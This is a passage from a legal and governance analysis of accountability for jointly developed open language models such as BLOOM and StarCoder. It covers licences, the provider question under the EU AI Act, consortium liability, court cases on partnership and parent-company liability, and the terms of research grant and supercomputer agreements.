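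Withholding a source can protect the people whose data it contains, but it also makes it harder for them to find out that they are in it. BigScience redacted personal identifiers, such as social security numbers, only from OSCAR, the source it considered riskiest. OSCAR is a collection of web pages that made up 38 per cent of the training data. The other sources could still contain personal information, and the model card warns that BLOOM may contain some.

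### Complaints and maintenance

The only contact on the model card is a Google Groups mailing list, which is also the contact address on the paper by Le Scao and colleagues. People can also start a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page, but no named person has to reply in either place.

Suppose someone finds BLOOM reproducing their medical history. Either the holder of the "bigscience" account or Hugging Face, which operates the site, could take the model down. The institution hosting the source text could delete it from the dataset. Changing the model itself would take computing time and skilled staff, but BigScience no longer has a computing grant or a way to pay staff. If the person found the problem in a product built on BLOOM, they would probably complain to the company that sells it. The model card recommends that users of the model give affected people a way to send feedback,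 such as an email address.

Jernite and colleagues intended the card to be a "living document" that contributors would update as they ran new tests. In the same article, they wrote that the collaboration was winding down and encouraged others to carry on the work. The card has changed since, but it still lists a breakdown of participants, further evaluation metrics and an estimate of carbon emissions as "forthcoming".

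At least one person with moderation rights still seems to read what users submit to the page. In August 2024, a user called "christopher" closed *Update README.md*, an edit that reza172172 (2024) had proposed without explanation. The same user closed a later thread, *Security test*, in which hackeronetestt was checking what outsiders had permission to do. These closures don't show that anyone has agreed to repair the model, which people still download nearly 12,000 times a month.

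### The BLOOM licence

BigScience wrote its own licence, known as a Responsible AI License (RAIL). It lets people copy, modify and distribute BLOOM free of charge, but an appendix bans 13 kinds of use, including harassing others and giving medical advice. The organisers first considered banning commercial use, but decided against it because they found it hard to define and often less relevant to the risk of harm than other features of an application.

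The licensor, meaning the party that grants these rights, is "the participants of BigScience". The licence doesn't list them, so they could be the 1,200 people who registered or the 365 whose contributions the organisers could trace. Its definition of licensor also includes people or entities that may have rights in the model or that distribute it. Hugging Face distributes BLOOM, so it is arguably a licensor too. ScanCode LicenseDB, a public catalogue of licences, lists "HuggingFace" as the owner of BigScience's licence, although this may only mean that the company published the text.

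When it is unclear who the licensor is, users who want permission have trouble knowing whom to ask. In *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, yjernite invited comments on the terms. A researcher who works on hiding messages in ordinary text objected to the rule that users must disclose machine-generated text, because it would affect the researcher's whole field. The FAQ for a later version, *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, advises people to contact the licensor if their use is banned but seems harmless. With BLOOM, they would have to work out which participants could grant an exception on behalf of the rest.

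Anyone who passes BLOOM on must include the use restrictions as an enforceable term in their own agreements, so a company that offers a chatbot based on BLOOM could enforce them against a customer who breaks them. It is less clear who can act if the company does nothing. *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023), a blog post about the later version of the licence, gives the example of a person who uses a company's modified model to harass someone online. It answers "I don't know" to whether the victim or BigScience can sue the harasser for breaking the licence, whether the company has to do it, and whether BigScience can sue the company if it doesn't.

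The victim could best argue that the restrictions exist partly for their benefit, because some legal systems let the intended beneficiary of a contract enforce it. BLOOM's licence has no clause on this, so the victim would have to persuade a court. Ordinary harassment law would probably be a better route. A BigScience participant who wanted to sue would first have to show that they held rights in the model or could act for those who did.

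In the licence's clause on updates, BigScience reserves the right to update BLOOM electronically, to modify its output through updates, and to restrict any use that violates the licence, "remotely or otherwise". Users must make reasonable efforts to run the latest version, but nothing obliges BigScience to produce updates. The right to restrict use remotely is mostly theoretical when people run the model on their own computers, because only a company that runs a model as an online service can cut off a user. *CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1*, BigCode's FAQ for a similar licence, acknowledges that BigCode's models have no built-in mechanism for restricting them.

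The licence also excludes the contributors' liability to users, except where the law requires liability, as it may for deliberate or grossly negligent acts. This exclusion does not bind the person whose medical history was revealed, because that person never accepted the licence.

### Who is BLOOM's provider?

BLOOM's training used about 3.9 × 10^23 operations, nearly four times the Commission's indicative threshold. The model generates text in 46 languages, and anyone in the EU can download it. The remaining question is who, if anyone, released it under their own name as part of a commercial activity.

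**Hugging Face** helped to found BigScience, managed the programme, paid part of the costs and stepped in when consensus failed. It strongly resembles a coordinator, which is the party the Commission would usually hold accountable, and it has an address and assets. The main argument against holding it accountable is that the model card lists BigScience as the developer and mentions Hugging Face only among the funders. Hugging Face could say that it only hosted and supported other people's work. But BigScience's website is a section of Hugging Face's, and no other organisation seems to have a better claim to the name. A regulator could reasonably treat "BigScience" as a label under which Hugging Face released a model that it had organised.

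Treating BigScience itself as the responsible body fits the documents best. Its name is on the model card, the licence and the repository account, and Le Scao and colleagues write that BigScience, rather than Hugging Face, coordinated BLOOM's development. But BigScience is not registered, never had the means to raise proper funds, and ended its organised work before the model came out. Even if it counted as an "other body" under the Act, the Commission would probably still write to Hugging Face.

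On one view, BLOOM had no provider at all, because it was a research project that nobody supplied commercially. BigScience's *How to join* told prospective members that the goal was "NOT to provide ready-to-use NLP [natural language processing] models for production", and the model card describes BLOOM as a way to enable public research. However, the licence permits commercial products, and the card lists the general public among the intended users. GENCI's announcement quoted a French minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, who hoped that "all innovative players" would develop new applications with BLOOM. The model was also released publicly on the platform of a company that distributes models as a business, which makes it hard to present the release as purely academic.

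Hugging Face is therefore the most likely provider, though a court could disagree, mainly because of the name. If it is the provider, BigScience's records will help with the training-data summary, because each dataset is documented separately and the organisers know which sources they may share.

BLOOM's 13 banned uses may disqualify it from the Act's open-source exemption. Some of the bans only repeat the law, but the ban on medical advice, for example, rules out a whole field, including uses that may be lawful. Without the exemption, the provider will also have to produce the full technical documentation, and volunteers who left in 2022 hold some of the knowledge needed to write it.

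### BigCode

BigCode, a follow-up project that builds models for writing computer code, had a more definite structure. Harm de Vries of the software company ServiceNow proposed it to Wolf after seeing BigScience, and ServiceNow and Hugging Face announced it in September 2022. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) describes how the project worked and was meant as an example for later projects. Eight of its nine authors worked for the two companies, so it is an insiders' account.

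| | BigScience | BigCode |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the project | Computing grant and voluntary participation | Research collaboration agreement between Hugging Face and ServiceNow |
| Last word in a dispute | Consensus on paper, often Hugging Face in practice | Steering committee led by Harm de Vries (ServiceNow) and Leandro von Werra (Hugging Face) |
| Request to remove data | General mailing list | Opt-out form and a contact address for specific concerns |
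| Approval of the model's release | Nobody named | Nobody named |
| Later fixes to the model | Nobody named | Nobody named |

BigCode was a large project, with 675 participants by May 2023. Unlike BigScience, it was run by two companies that had signed an agreement and put named people in charge. The card also records who did what. ServiceNow collected the code for the training dataset, The Stack. Hugging Face supplied the machines that trained StarCoder, the main model, and paid $39,000 to the workers who labelled private information so that BigCode could train a tool to remove it. An outsider who found a password that the tool had missed would at least know which two companies to ask.

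The biggest improvement was in handling data. Programmers can check whether The Stack contains their code and ask BigCode to remove it, using their account on the code-sharing site GitHub to prove that it is theirs. By the time BigCode prepared StarCoder's training data, 44 people had asked for their code to be removed. The project planned to update the dataset about every three months. It also said that if it could no longer maintain The Stack, it would stop distributing the dataset in its current form and restrict its use further. BigScience had no comparable plan for BLOOM.

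These promises apply to the dataset. If someone opts out after training, their code is removed from the next version of The Stack, but StarCoder has already been trained on it. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that removing particular information from trained weights remains an unsolved problem. They could nevertheless have said who would decide whether to retrain the model, add a filter or withdraw it. The card's section on governing the model covers only the licence and a tool that traces generated code to its source. It does not specify who approves tests, handles incidents or bears the cost of a claim. The agreement between the companies may cover some of this, but the card summarises only the agreement's research aims.

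In the copy of BigCode's licence at ScanCode LicenseDB, the licensor keeps the right to restrict uses that break the terms, but the clause no longer mentions updating the model or requires users to run the latest version. This is more realistic, but it removes the only hint that a corrected version might appear.

BigCode did not have to settle who the provider was either, because StarCoder's base version fell just below the Commission's compute threshold. The model has 15.5 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, which works out to about 9.3 × 10^22 operations. A somewhat larger successor would cross the threshold. The Commission would then have two identifiable companies to contact, but it would still have to decide whether one or both were the provider.

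## Choosing a legal form and what it makes partners liable for

BigScience had no legal form, and BigCode was based on an agreement between two companies. Partners can also set up a company or foundation, or ask several governments to create a public body. The legal form affects whom an injured person can sue and whether one partner may have to pay for another's mistake, but courts also look at how the partners behaved.

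| | Whom a victim can sue | Do partners answer for one another? | Main reason to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal collaboration | Participants and usually their employers | Normally no, unless a court finds a partnership | Quick to start and easy to join |
| Contractual consortium | Each partner separately | Normally no, unless a court finds a partnership | Suits grants, and partners keep their own staff and rights |
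| Jointly owned company or foundation | The company or foundation, and any owner that was itself at fault | No, beyond the money they put in | One body can hire, insure and act as provider |
| EDIC or ERIC | The public body itself | Normally only up to their contributions | Lasting infrastructure with government backing |

### What each form offers

An informal collaboration usually cannot be sued as a group, so a claimant has to sue the participants. In most legal systems an employer is liable for the negligence of staff doing their jobs, which makes universities and companies the realistic defendants. A volunteer who worked on the model at weekends has no employer who is liable for that work, and probably has little money. An informal arrangement suits a short project whose output few people will rely on, but it suits a widely used model badly because the group cannot sign a maintenance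 contract or buy insurance.

A contractual consortium has a written division of work but no legal personality. Most EU-funded research projects take this form. Each partner normally answers only for its own conduct. In the invented case, the patient would have a good argument against start-up C, whose filter failed, and a fairly good one against company B, which trained the model without checking the data. University A neither supplied the filter nor trained the model, so the patient would have to show that A had taken on the job of checking the others' work or had broken a duty it owed as the provider.

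A jointly owned company can hold the weights, employ people to maintain them and put its own name in the provider field. If it cannot pay a claim, its shareholders normally lose only what they invested. A foundation works similarly but has no shareholders, and a board runs it for a stated purpose. The Polish model Bielik has a foundation as its provider. Both forms take time and money to set up, and a university may need approval from its ministry or governing board before it can own part of a company.

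Registering a consortium does not guarantee its members limited liability. The European Economic Interest Grouping, a legal form that EU law has offered for cross-border cooperation since the 1980s, can sign contracts and appear in court, but its members have unlimited joint and several liability for its debts.

The fourth option is a public body under EU law. The European Commission sets up a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC) at the request of at least three member states. The older European Research Infrastructure Consortium (ERIC) is the equivalent for research facilities. Both have legal personality, and their members are liable only up to their contributions unless the statutes provide for more. An ERIC whose members have limited liability must also insure itself against the risks of building and running its infrastructure, which benefits anyone it harms. In 2024 the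 Commission created an EDIC for language technology, ALT-EDIC, with its seat in Villers-Cotterêts, France.

However, the members of an ERIC are states and international organisations. An EDIC can admit other participants, but governments lead it. If a university trains a model for such a body under contract, the limit on members' liability does not protect the university. These forms suit a series of models over ten years much better than one model on a three-year grant.

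### When a court finds a partnership anyway

Members of the first two forms often overlook the risk that a court can treat them as a partnership even if their contract says they are not one. Nearly every American state has adopted some version of the Uniform Partnership Act, under which two or more persons form a partnership when they carry on a business for profit as co-owners. The 1997 version adds that this applies "whether or not the persons intend to form a partnership".

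A joint venture is roughly a partnership for a single project, and American courts apply much the same rules to both. The test for whether a joint venture exists varies by state, but courts usually look for an agreement, a common purpose, shared control and shared profits. Many also ask whether the parties agreed to share losses.

A model consortium easily meets the first two elements. Control depends on how the partners make decisions. If A, B and C each have a vote on a steering committee that approves the budget and the release, they probably share control. If B decides everything and the others only send staff, they probably don't. Under the act, co-owning property such as the weights does not by itself create a partnership. Sharing profits is stronger evidence, because anyone who receives a share of a business's profits is presumed to be a partner, with exceptions for payments such as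 wages, rent and interest.

A partnership is liable for a wrong that one partner commits in the ordinary course of its business, and under the 1997 act all partners are jointly and severally liable for the partnership's obligations. The original 1914 act already had this rule for wrongful acts, but not for ordinary contract debts. A claimant generally has to try the partnership's own assets first, but a consortium without a bank account has almost none. The patient could then collect the whole sum from University A, even though nobody at A had seen the faulty data.

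A clause that denies any partnership still helps, especially in disputes between the partners. In *Energy Transfer Partners v Enterprise Products Partners* (2020), two pipeline companies had agreed that neither would be bound to a joint project until their boards approved it and they signed further contracts. A jury found that their conduct had made them partners, which led to an award of more than $500 million. The Texas Supreme Court upheld an appeal court's decision to throw out the award, because the companies had never met those conditions. But both companies had signed the agreement. A patient who never saw the consortium's contract can argue that its wording should count for much less, and that the court should look at what the partners did.

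Project websites complicate this slightly by calling every participant a "partner". Under the act, people who let others present them as partners can be liable, but only to someone who relied on that description when entering into a transaction. That might include a cloud company that gave the consortium credit, but it would not include the patient.

### Does a non-profit project share profits?

A grant-funded consortium usually does not operate for profit, because the grant reimburses costs and each organisation spends its part on its own staff and equipment. According to the official comment on the Uniform Partnership Act (1997), an unincorporated non-profit organisation is not a partnership even if its activity counts as a business. Several states go further and treat a non-profit association as a separate legal entity whose members are not liable merely because they belong to it.

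The answer can change once a project includes companies. If company B builds a chatbot on the model and keeps the revenue, the partners do not share B's profit. If A, B and C sell access to the model through a joint website and split the surplus 50/30/20, they fairly clearly meet the profit element. A's status as a university would not help much, since the test concerns the activity they run together. The partners may not notice the change, because the team, the website and the name stay the same when sales begin.

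Texas courts also apply a related doctrine, joint enterprise, which can make public and non-profit bodies liable for each other. It requires a common financial interest, but not necessarily a profit. In *Texas Department of Transportation v Able* (2000), the state's highway department and Houston's transit authority had built and run a carpool lane together. The Texas Supreme Court held the department responsible for the transit authority's negligence after a crash, partly because both had gained financially from the arrangement. Two years later, in *St. Joseph Hospital v Wolff*, the same court found no joint enterprise between a hospital and a medical foundation that trained surgeons together, because their financial interests in the programme were separate.

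Most model consortia look more like the surgeons' programme. The partners save money by training one model instead of several, but each then uses it for its own research or products. An American court is therefore unlikely to find a partnership if the project is purely grant-funded, but the risk rises a good deal when the partners share income.

### The default rules in Germany and France

Under section 705 of the German Civil Code, people form a civil-law partnership, or GbR, by agreeing to promote a common purpose. The purpose doesn't have to be profit, and building a research model can qualify. They don't have to register the partnership or write anything down. These rules should worry German research consortia more than the American ones do.

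Since a reform that took effect in 2024, the partners' liability depends largely on whether they want the group to deal with outsiders. If they do, the GbR has legal capacity and its partners are personally, jointly and severally liable for its obligations. An agreement among them to limit this liability has no effect on outsiders. If they cooperate only internally, and each signs contracts in its own name, this rule does not apply. The code presumes an outward-facing partnership when the partners run an enterprise under a common name, so a consortium that licenses and supports a model under its project name is more at risk of this liability than one that only meets to coordinate research. German courts also hold a GbR responsible for wrongs its managing partners commit in that role, so the other partners can be liable for that harm too.

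France falls between the two. Article 1832 of its Civil Code defines a company or partnership (*société*) as a common enterprise that people set up to share profits or to benefit from savings. The reference to savings matters to a consortium because its members save money by sharing the cost of a training run. French courts also look for contributions from each member, a willingness to share losses and an intention to work together as associates. A typical grant project may lack some of these.

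Under French law, each partner in an unregistered partnership is normally liable only for the contracts it signs. If the partners openly act as partners, each becomes liable for what the others do in that role. This liability is joint and several if the partnership's business is commercial; otherwise each partner pays only a share. An academic consortium would therefore be somewhat safer under French law than German law, at least until it started selling something.

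A consortium with members in ten countries first has to work out which country's rules apply. The partners can choose a law to govern their contract, but a claim by an injured outsider often falls under the law of the place where the harm occurred.

### Why a separate company does not always protect its owners

A company protects its owners from liability for its debts. English courts rarely disregard that protection, and do so mainly when an owner uses a company to escape an existing obligation. But an owner can also owe a duty directly to someone harmed, and if it breaches that duty, a court can hold it liable without disregarding the protection.

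In *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019), the leading English case on parent company liability, 1,826 villagers alleged that a copper mine in Zambia had discharged toxic material into their drinking water. They sued the mine's operator, KCM, and KCM's English parent company, Vedanta. Sheridan, Burgess and Swithinbank (2019), in *Case Comment*, explain why the UK Supreme Court let the claim against Vedanta proceed. Owning a subsidiary gives the parent an opportunity to manage its operations, but no duty to do so. Liability depends on how far the parent used that opportunity to "take over, intervene in, control, supervise or advise" the management of the activity.

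The court described several ways a parent company might owe a duty. It might issue group-wide safety guidelines that contain errors, which a subsidiary then follows. It might train the subsidiary's staff and enforce its standards. It might also tell the public that it supervises the subsidiary, even if it does not. This last possibility could matter to any university that advertises its oversight of "responsible AI" at a company it partly owns.

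In *Vedanta*, the court decided only that English courts could hear the case. The companies later settled with more than 2,500 villagers, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Vedanta Resources PLC and another (Appellants) v Lungowe and others (Respondents)*, so no court had to rule on whether Vedanta had been negligent.

In *Okpabi v Shell* (2021), a case about oil leaks in Nigeria, the Supreme Court refined the test. In *Extraterritorial liability of parent company for the torts of its subsidiary*, Wilde (2021) stresses the court's distinction between controlling a company and managing a particular activity. A subsidiary can remain in charge on paper while its parent's staff run part of the operation, so a court has to look beyond the organisation chart to who actually made the decisions about the pipelines.

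In *Okpabi*, Shell's Nigerian subsidiary operated the pipelines on behalf of an unincorporated joint venture with several participants, according to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2021). The appeal concerned only the subsidiary and its parent, and left open what the other participants might owe.

### BHP and the Samarco dam

The BHP case, which went to a full trial, concerned the Fundão dam in south-east Brazil. The dam belonged to Samarco, a company owned equally by the mining groups BHP and Vale. It collapsed on 5 November 2015, releasing more than 40 million cubic metres of mining waste. The collapse killed 19 people, destroyed a village and polluted the River Doce as far as the sea. More than 600,000 people, businesses and public bodies sued BHP's parent companies in England.

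BHP argued that Samarco ran the dam and that BHP had only done what shareholders normally do. In *Município de Mariana v BHP*, the High Court judge, O'Farrell (2025), disagreed after 50 days of trial hearings. BHP's internal rules classified Samarco as a "non-controlled joint venture", but she did not treat that classification as decisive. BHP and Vale appointed Samarco's board, and BHP's appointees could not vote for a large investment until BHP had approved it. In October 2005, for example, BHP's board approved its $589 million share of an expansion, and Samarco's board approved the project the next day. BHP staff also sat on Samarco's committees and audited its risks.

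Neither owner could control Samarco alone, since almost every board decision needed both to agree. O'Farrell treated this as shared control, so BHP could not avoid responsibility by citing Vale's veto. University consortia often give each partner a veto so that none can dominate. By her reasoning, that veto might help show that every partner shared control.

She held BHP liable on two grounds, both under Brazilian law. The country's environmental legislation makes anyone "directly or indirectly responsible" for a polluting activity strictly liable, so the claimants did not have to prove fault. She also found BHP at fault under the general rule in Article 186 of the Civil Code. Engineers had seen seepage and cracks for years, and she considered it imprudent to keep raising the dam without a proper written analysis of its stability. She rejected a third claim, that BHP had broken a controlling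 shareholder's duties under company law, because those duties protect the company and its shareholders, not the public.

The claimants accepted that their fault-based claim could not rest on BHP's shareholding alone and that they had to show what BHP itself had done or failed to do. The legal experts on both sides agreed that Brazilian law makes parties jointly and severally liable when they unlawfully cause the same damage. BHP had brought its own claim against Vale, and when the two companies settled it in July 2024, they announced that each would bear half of whatever the claimants won in England. That agreement divides the liability between the owners, but the claimants can still seek the full amount from BHP.

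O'Farrell refused BHP permission to appeal on liability in January 2026, and the Court of Appeal did the same on 6 May, according to Clifford Chance's *Where foreign law is fact, is appeal a fiction?* (2026). No further appeal is normally possible. In *Municipio de Mariana & Ors v BHP Group (UK) Ltd & Anor*, the appeal judge Fraser (2026) explained that English courts treat foreign law as a question of fact, and that appeal judges rarely overturn a trial judge's findings of fact. He thought O'Farrell had ample evidence for hers. The refusal makes the result secure for the claimants but adds little to English law on when an owner is liable.

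The court has not yet decided how much BHP must pay. Fraser expected the next trial to start in the second part of 2027 and run into 2028. According to Rose (2026), in *Fight for control of Mariana Dam litigation heads to Court of Appeal*, the claimants' law firm, PGMBM, gives the start date as April 2027. By either date, the victims will have waited more than eleven years. PGMBM is also fighting a committee of its clients that wants to replace it.

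### Deepwater Horizon and the partners that did not drill

BHP was closely involved in Samarco, whereas the Deepwater Horizon disaster shows what can happen to partners that mostly supply money. On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the drilling rig killed 11 workers and caused the largest offshore oil spill in American history. BP operated the well. Anadarko owned 25 per cent of it and MOEX, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Mitsui, owned 10 per cent, but neither took part in the drilling.

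The US government sued Anadarko for penalties under the Clean Water Act, which penalises the owner of a facility that spills oil, whether or not the owner was at fault. Federal judge Carl Barbier ruled in 2012 that the co-owners were automatically liable, and the Fifth Circuit appeals court agreed in an opinion by Benavides (2014). When BP and Anadarko asked for a rehearing, the Fifth Circuit (2014) called the act's penalty section "a strict liability provision" and refused to change its decision.

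Barbier later set Anadarko's penalty at $159.5 million. *Anadarko Ordered To Pay $159.5 Million Fine for 2010 Gulf Spill* (Stempel, 2015) reported that he found the company was not at fault but that its stake made it part of the "polluting enterprise". The spill amounted to 3.19 million barrels for legal purposes, so the penalty was $50 a barrel. The maximum for a company that had not been grossly negligent was $1,100 a barrel, or about $3.5 billion. Anadarko's lack of fault seems to have greatly reduced its penalty.

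Anadarko objected that penalising a non-operator for events beyond its control was inconsistent with the act's purpose, according to OE Digital's *Anadarko hit with US$159.5 million Macondo fine*. Past practice gave Anadarko some support, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2015) described the pursuit of non-operating owners after an oil spill as almost unprecedented.

The partners paid far more to BP than to the government. Energy Voice reported that Anadarko agreed in 2011 to pay BP $4 billion towards damage claims and the clean-up, but not fines. This payment was about 25 times Anadarko's later penalty. According to gCaptain, MOEX paid BP more than $1 billion for its share of the costs and settled federal and state pollution claims for $90 million.

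| | Stake in the well | Paid to BP | Paid in penalties and pollution settlements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anadarko | 25% | $4 billion | $159.5 million |
| MOEX | 10% | over $1 billion | $90 million |

The Clean Water Act penalties followed from ownership of the well. The payments to BP settled disputes over how the co-owners should share the cost, which depended partly on their operating agreement and partly on the Oil Pollution Act, which makes offshore leaseholders responsible for clean-up and damage. Ordinary negligence played little part, because in 2011 Barbier had dismissed negligence claims against Anadarko and MOEX. He held that access to information about the well did not give them a duty to intervene in how BP drilled it. Without the two statutes and the contract, a partner that took no part in the drilling might have paid very little.

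### How far these cases apply to software

The Deepwater Horizon penalties are the hardest to apply to AI. Congress made the owners of oil facilities liable for penalties, and no similar rule covers the co-owners of a language model. If A is the provider under the EU AI Act, C's 20 per cent share in the project does not make C liable for a fifth of A's fine, although their contract might. A legislature could write an ownership rule for AI, which would cover even partners that had never worked on the training code.

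The BHP judgment is also partly tied to its subject, because Brazil's strict liability for polluters has no obvious application to a chatbot. The finding of fault could apply more widely, because Article 186 covers negligence in general. However, Linklaters' *English court finds BHP liable for Brazilian dam collapse* emphasises that the court applied Brazilian law to Brazilian facts. Another law firm, Macfarlanes, leaves open whether a court applying English law to similar facts would reach the same conclusion.

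*Vedanta* and *Okpabi* are the most applicable here because they use ordinary negligence principles. Suppose A, B and C set up a company, ModelCo, to publish their model. If A's only involvement is voting on the annual budget, it is probably safe from liability. But if A's researchers also run the release tests, notice that the model repeats patient records and recommend publishing it anyway, A has taken over part of the relevant activity. Being a shareholder would not protect A from a claim about its own tests.

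This situation is likely to be common. Samarco had its own engineers and managers, and the claimants needed a long trial to show how much BHP had been involved. ModelCo might have only two employees and buy all other work from its owners, with C preparing the data under contract and B running the training. A claimant could then blame each of them for its own work without proving that it controlled the company. Forming a company therefore protects the members of a research consortium better against the company's unpaid bills than against claims over bad data or careless testing.

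The type of harm is a bigger obstacle. Mines and pipelines injure people and ruin land, which negligence law has long covered. A language model more often causes financial loss, damages a reputation or reveals something private. English negligence law rarely compensates purely financial loss, and a patient whose diagnosis leaked would have a stronger claim under data protection law. The comparison with a mine works best if the model is part of a medical device and a wrong answer physically injures someone.

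Partners also lose control sooner when they release open weights. BHP and Vale could have stopped work on the dam at any time before it collapsed, but a model's makers cannot stop people who have downloaded it from running it. A company that retrains the model may also introduce the fault itself. A claimant would have to focus on decisions the partners made before the release, or on what they did with the publishing account afterwards. Open projects may unintentionally make this easier, because their public training logs and discussions show who knew what.

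A supercomputing centre that only keeps the machine running faces less risk of liability than Transocean did as owner of the Deepwater Horizon. Transocean had to pay $1 billion in Clean Water Act fines, but it also operated the rig, whereas such a centre doesn't decide what the model learns. If the centre's staff also choose the data or test the model, as they might when it is a full partner, it should expect the same treatment as the other partners.

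The cost of litigation may matter more than any of these legal differences. By early 2026 the two sides in the BHP case had together spent more than £300 million. Spending that much is feasible when there are hundreds of thousands of claimants and billions in possible damages. One patient with a leaked diagnosis cannot afford 50 days in court to prove who controlled a steering committee, and would need a rule that makes the defendant cheaper to identify.

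Partners might decide to stay out of safety work because they think the owner that supervises least is liable for the least. Sheridan and colleagues think parent companies would be wrong to read *Vedanta* this way, because active risk management also prevents the harm that leads to claims. They are probably right about large mining groups, which have a lot to lose from a disaster. A university with a small stake in a model would be more tempted to stay out, especially if another partner is the provider. The consortium can counter this by giving one partner the job of testing and paying for that partner's insurance, so that the partner doing the most careful work does not also carry the most risk.

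## Writing the split into grant, consortium and computing agreements

A partner that takes on the testing needs money to do it and written promises from the other partners. A publicly funded consortium could put those promises in three contracts: the grant agreement with the funder, the consortium agreement among the partners, and the terms for using the supercomputer. DESCA's *Model Consortium Agreement for Horizon Europe* (2024), a template for EU research projects, advises partners to sign the consortium agreement first. But the partners can negotiate little of the grant agreement, and they may not agree on anything that contradicts it.

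### The grant agreement

EU grants follow model agreements, which the European Commission adapts from a common template for each programme. Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, uses the *HE MGA* (2026). OpenEuroLLM gets its money from another programme, Digital Europe, which uses the *General Model Grant Agreement for the Digital Europe Programme (DIGITAL)* (2023). The main clauses should be very similar, but the partners still need to check the agreement they sign.

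Under the Horizon Europe text, the coordinator must monitor whether the partners do the work properly, communicate with the funder, check the quality and completeness of reports before submitting them, and distribute the money. It normally cannot delegate these tasks. Most of them are administrative, so a coordinator could confirm that an evaluation report is complete without knowing whether the tests would have caught a leaked patient record. EMDESK's *Horizon Europe Grant Agreement*, a guide for people who run such projects, warns that coordinators often budget too little even for the administration.

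All the partners are jointly responsible for the technical work. If one fails to do its part, the others must get somebody else to do it, and the maximum grant stays the same. According to EMDESK, which cites the European Commission's official commentary, the *Annotated Grant Agreement* (2025), this applies whatever a partner's reason for leaving. If start-up C went bankrupt halfway through the invented project, University A and company B would have to find someone to finish preparing the data, and might have to pay for it themselves.

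This promise is made to the funder and covers only the work in the project description annexed to the grant agreement. If that description includes training and publishing a model but not answering complaints, the partners don't owe the funder a complaints service. The best time to add testing and maintenance is during proposal writing, when the partners can still ask for money to pay for that work. The promise doesn't make A and B liable to the patient for C's faulty filter, although the patient's lawyer might cite it as evidence that all three ran the project together.

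Under Article 33, the funder is not liable for any damage the project causes to the partners or outsiders, even if the funder was grossly negligent. The partners must compensate the funder for damage they cause it intentionally or through gross negligence. The funder can suspend or end a grant over a serious breach, including a breach of the ethics rules, after giving the partners 30 days to respond. But it does not own the results, so stopping the money does not let it take the model offline.

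### The consortium agreement

The Commission does not sign the consortium agreement or control its content, as the University of Magdeburg's (OVGU) guidance page *Consortium Agreement* explains. Most partners still start from the DESCA template, which BayFOR, Bavaria's research funding centre, calls the de facto standard in *DESCA 2.1 released* (2026). The update mainly concerns partners that receive no EU money, changes in Belgian law, and claims against individual staff. HARMONY's *Consortium Agreement* (2026), for a project on marine pollution, shows how one consortium completed the template.

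Under DESCA, the partners don't have to compensate each other for indirect losses such as lost profits, except after a breach of confidentiality. DESCA also caps each partner's total liability to the others at either once or twice its share of the project's costs, and HARMONY chose once. Suppose the invented project cost €3 million and C's share was 20 per cent. With HARMONY's cap, C would owe the other partners at most €600,000. If cleaning up after the leak cost them €1 million, they would bear the remaining €400,000. A cap of twice C's share would be €1.2 million, which would cover the whole sum if C had the money. The cap does not protect a partner that acted intentionally or with gross negligence, so A and B would have a strong incentive to argue that C was grossly negligent.

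Under another clause, which may help C more, partners supply materials to each other without any warranty, and the recipient is "entirely and solely liable" for how it uses them. C could argue that B accepted the dataset as it was and chose to train on it. B could reply that DESCA also obliges partners to take reasonable measures to ensure that what they supply is accurate. That may not help B, because the patient records were presumably accurate, and the leak was harmful for that reason. A consortium that trains a model should replace this general wording with terms that specify what the partner supplying the data has to filter out and what the partner training the model has to check before training.

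DESCA makes each partner solely liable for harm to outsiders that results from its own work. According to its comments, the partners can limit liability only among themselves. If the law makes A liable, the patient can therefore sue A first, and for more than A's cap. A clause that makes C responsible for the training data would also not protect A, as the provider, from a fine by the Commission. It would only help A recover money from C afterwards. It is not entirely clear from DESCA whether C's cap would apply to that claim too.

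The partners make formal decisions in a General Assembly, where each has one vote. If the assembly finds that a partner has broken the agreement, that partner has 30 days to fix the breach. If the breach is substantial and isn't fixed, the assembly can declare the partner a "defaulting party", which removes its vote and can end its participation. This procedure suits a partner that delivers its work late, but it is much too slow for a leaked diagnosis, because even an extraordinary meeting requires seven days' notice. Expelling C would also remove the people who know how the filter works.

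Decisions at a meeting need two-thirds of the votes cast, so any two of the three partners can outvote the third. A partner can veto a decision that would severely affect its own work, costs, liabilities or other legitimate interests, which presumably includes a decision to release a model that might lead to lawsuits. But DESCA's list of decisions for the assembly does not include releasing a model, so there may be no decision to veto.

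B might instead rely on the rules for publishing results, which require 45 days' notice to the other partners. They then have 30 days to object, but only to protect their own results, existing know-how or confidential information. A partner worried about harm to the public would have to present it as harm to its own interests, and could request a delay of at most 90 days. These rules suit a journal article, which can be corrected later, but they are a poor way to decide whether to release open weights.

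Under DESCA, the coordinator also may not make binding declarations for the other partners or expand its role beyond its listed tasks. This causes a problem if A becomes the provider because it is the coordinator. C must give A the information it needs for its tasks as coordinator, but acting as provider is not one of them. The partners can fix this fairly easily by adding the provider role to the list and requiring B and C to supply the necessary records.

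### The computing terms

The computing agreement is usually the shortest of the three. OpenEuroLLM trained Prelude on Leonardo, which is subject to the access policy of CINECA (2024). The terms of LUMI (2026), a EuroHPC supercomputer in Finland, are mostly similar.

Both hosts leave the risk with the users. LUMI accepts no liability for any loss or injury, including from erroneous results. CINECA excludes liability as far as the law allows. LUMI backs up only some files and does not guarantee that it can restore them. After an account closes, its user has 90 days to request a copy of the files. B should therefore keep its own copies of the checkpoints, which engineers may later need to find out when the model started repeating a patient's record.

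LUMI may access users' files for security purposes and monitors its system for intrusions. It can suspend an account without notice if it has good reason to suspect a breach of its terms. CINECA can suspend access to deal with a security threat and withdraw it after serious or repeated violations. Its policy also bans any use that the EU AI Act does not allow. Either host can therefore stop a training run, but neither LUMI's terms nor CINECA's policy requires the host to look for dangerous content.

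Both sets of terms are addressed to the individual user. CINECA asks each user to tick a box accepting the policy, which makes users liable for damage they cause by breaking it, except through simple negligence. A doctoral student at A could accept these terms without the legal department knowing. The consortium agreement should specify which partner will cover a claim against a user. HARMONY's agreement bars partners from claiming damages from one another's staff unless the damage was intentional, but it would not prevent a claim by a host that had not signed it.

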